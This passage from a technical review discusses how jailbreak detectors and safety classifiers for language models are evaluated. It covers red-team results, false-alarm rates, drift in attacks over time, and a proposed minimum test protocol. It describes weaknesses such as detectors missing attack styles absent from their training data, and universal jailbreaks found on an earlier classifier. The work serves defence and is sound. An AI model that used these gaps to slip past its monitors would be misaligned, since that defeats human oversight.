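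These classifiers also withstood human attacks well. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded human attempts, Cunningham and colleagues used only exchanges from red-teamers whose other work was not in the training data. This precaution makes sense for any human test set, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. It also implies that the training data included some human attacks, so the classifiers may not have learned from machine-written examples alone.

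The result agrees with the human testing of the first Constitutional Classifiers, but the classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where harmful requests differ clearly from most ordinary traffic. Expert red-teamers outside the main programme, using automated tools and a good deal of effort, found attacks on an earlier version of the system that worked on all the test questions.

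A low average rate of false alarms can also hide a group of users who get most of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of these classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. A chemist would have seen far more false alarms than the average user. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer such questions at the same level of robustness.

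Length can have the same effect. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted sum of its errors, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. A threshold that added one percentage point of false alarms therefore had to raise recall by ten points. But the ordinary traffic they used to set the thresholds consisted of short prompts. In the test, one of their probes flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of harmless coding requests padded with up to a million tokens of program code. That probe scores a text by its highest-scoring token, and a longer text has more chances to contain a token with a high score.

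### Attacks that change over time

A threshold and a test set also become outdated. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens, using 3,900 human-written jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless WildChat prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

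At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a detector retrained every week caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for one that was never retrained. The result was the same whether people labelled each week's prompts or the detector labelled them itself. This self-training works only while attacks change slowly enough for last week's detector to label this week's attacks correctly. It also needs enough labelled data at the start. When the researchers began with one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of the jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught without retraining.

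The dates are partly reconstructed. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues sampled ten templates per day, favouring those with many or rising votes, and combined each with a different harmful request. The measured drift therefore depends on how well votes reflect use. The dataset also contains only single prompts built to work with any request. Escalation dialogues are harder to copy and share, so their tactics may change at a different speed, and no comparable dataset shows how fast.

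Piet and colleagues also report the reverse of the Crescendo result. They tested their detector, trained on human jailbreaks, on prompts from two automated methods absent from its training data. Among the prompts that produced a harmful reply, it caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. These are single prompts, and one of the methods adds strings of near-random characters, so they have little in common with escalation dialogues. Still, the results suggest that detection depends more on whether the detector was trained on similar attacks than on whether a person or a machine wrote them.

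To find such unfamiliar attacks, the researchers built a second system that tests a prompt's effect on a model rather than its wording. The system separates the jailbreak from the request, combines it with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers them. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. Its 1% false-positive rate is too high for automatic blocking, but the system could find new kinds of attack for an analyst to add to the training data.

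### A minimum evaluation

Many published tests cover only part of what a builder needs to know. *SafeDream* (2026), for example, evaluates an early-warning detector on three collections of multi-turn attacks, including SafeMTData, and all three are machine-written. Such a test can show how the detector handles several generators but not how it handles people. A minimum evaluation has four parts:

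1. Human attacks, such as MHJ, with every overlapping dialogue and goal removed from the training data.
2. Attacks from a generator family that supplied no training data, preferably with a different attacker model as well.
3. Real conversations with the same distribution of user turns as the attacks.
4. A threshold chosen on real conversations of this kind, and then fixed before the builder measures recall on either group of attacks.

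Each group of attacks needs its own length-matched sample of real conversations. A WildChat sample that matches MHJ is too long for a set of three-turn Crescendo dialogues. Matching also makes the sample less representative of real traffic, since most real conversations are shorter than most attacks. The builder should therefore also report the false-positive rate on the natural mix of conversations, and may need different thresholds for short and long ones, as Sheta and colleagues recommend.

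The threshold is chosen to meet the target false-positive rate on one sample of conversations, so measuring the true rate requires a separate sample. Both must be large. With a target of 0.1%, a threshold set on 2,000 conversations depends on the two that score highest, and using 20,000 makes it far more stable because it then depends on the top 20. Finding no false positives in 2,000 conversations would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.15%. WildChat has more than 400,000 multi-turn conversations, which is enough for both samples.

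At such low false-positive rates, attacks hidden among the harmless conversations can seriously distort the measurement. Piet and colleagues checked by hand the 1,200 prompts in their WildChat sample that had led to a toxic reply, and found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.27% of the sample. Without that check, a perfect detector would have appeared to have a false-positive rate of 0.27%, nearly three times a target of 0.1%. A builder can avoid this by reading only the few hundred highest-scoring conversations out of 20,000, since the rest don't affect the threshold.

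Human attacks are scarcer, which limits how finely a builder can divide the results. With all 537 MHJ conversations, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. For the 23 attacks whose main tactic is an unusual output format, the margin is about 20 points. A builder can use MHJ to tell that one classifier is clearly better than another, but not which of two similar classifiers handles a rare tactic better.

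MHJ contains no assistant replies and those in WildChat come from ChatGPT, so a classifier that reads replies could use the assistant's style to tell the two sets apart. Having the same model answer the user turns in both sets prevents this. If the labels describe the attack's outcome, a judge then has to label the regenerated attacks again.

Machine-written hard negatives still belong in the evaluation because, as Hu and colleagues point out, ordinary safe conversations rarely resemble jailbreaks in structure. But they need a separate false-positive rate, because mixing them into the sample that sets the threshold would make the threshold depend on how many the builder happened to generate.
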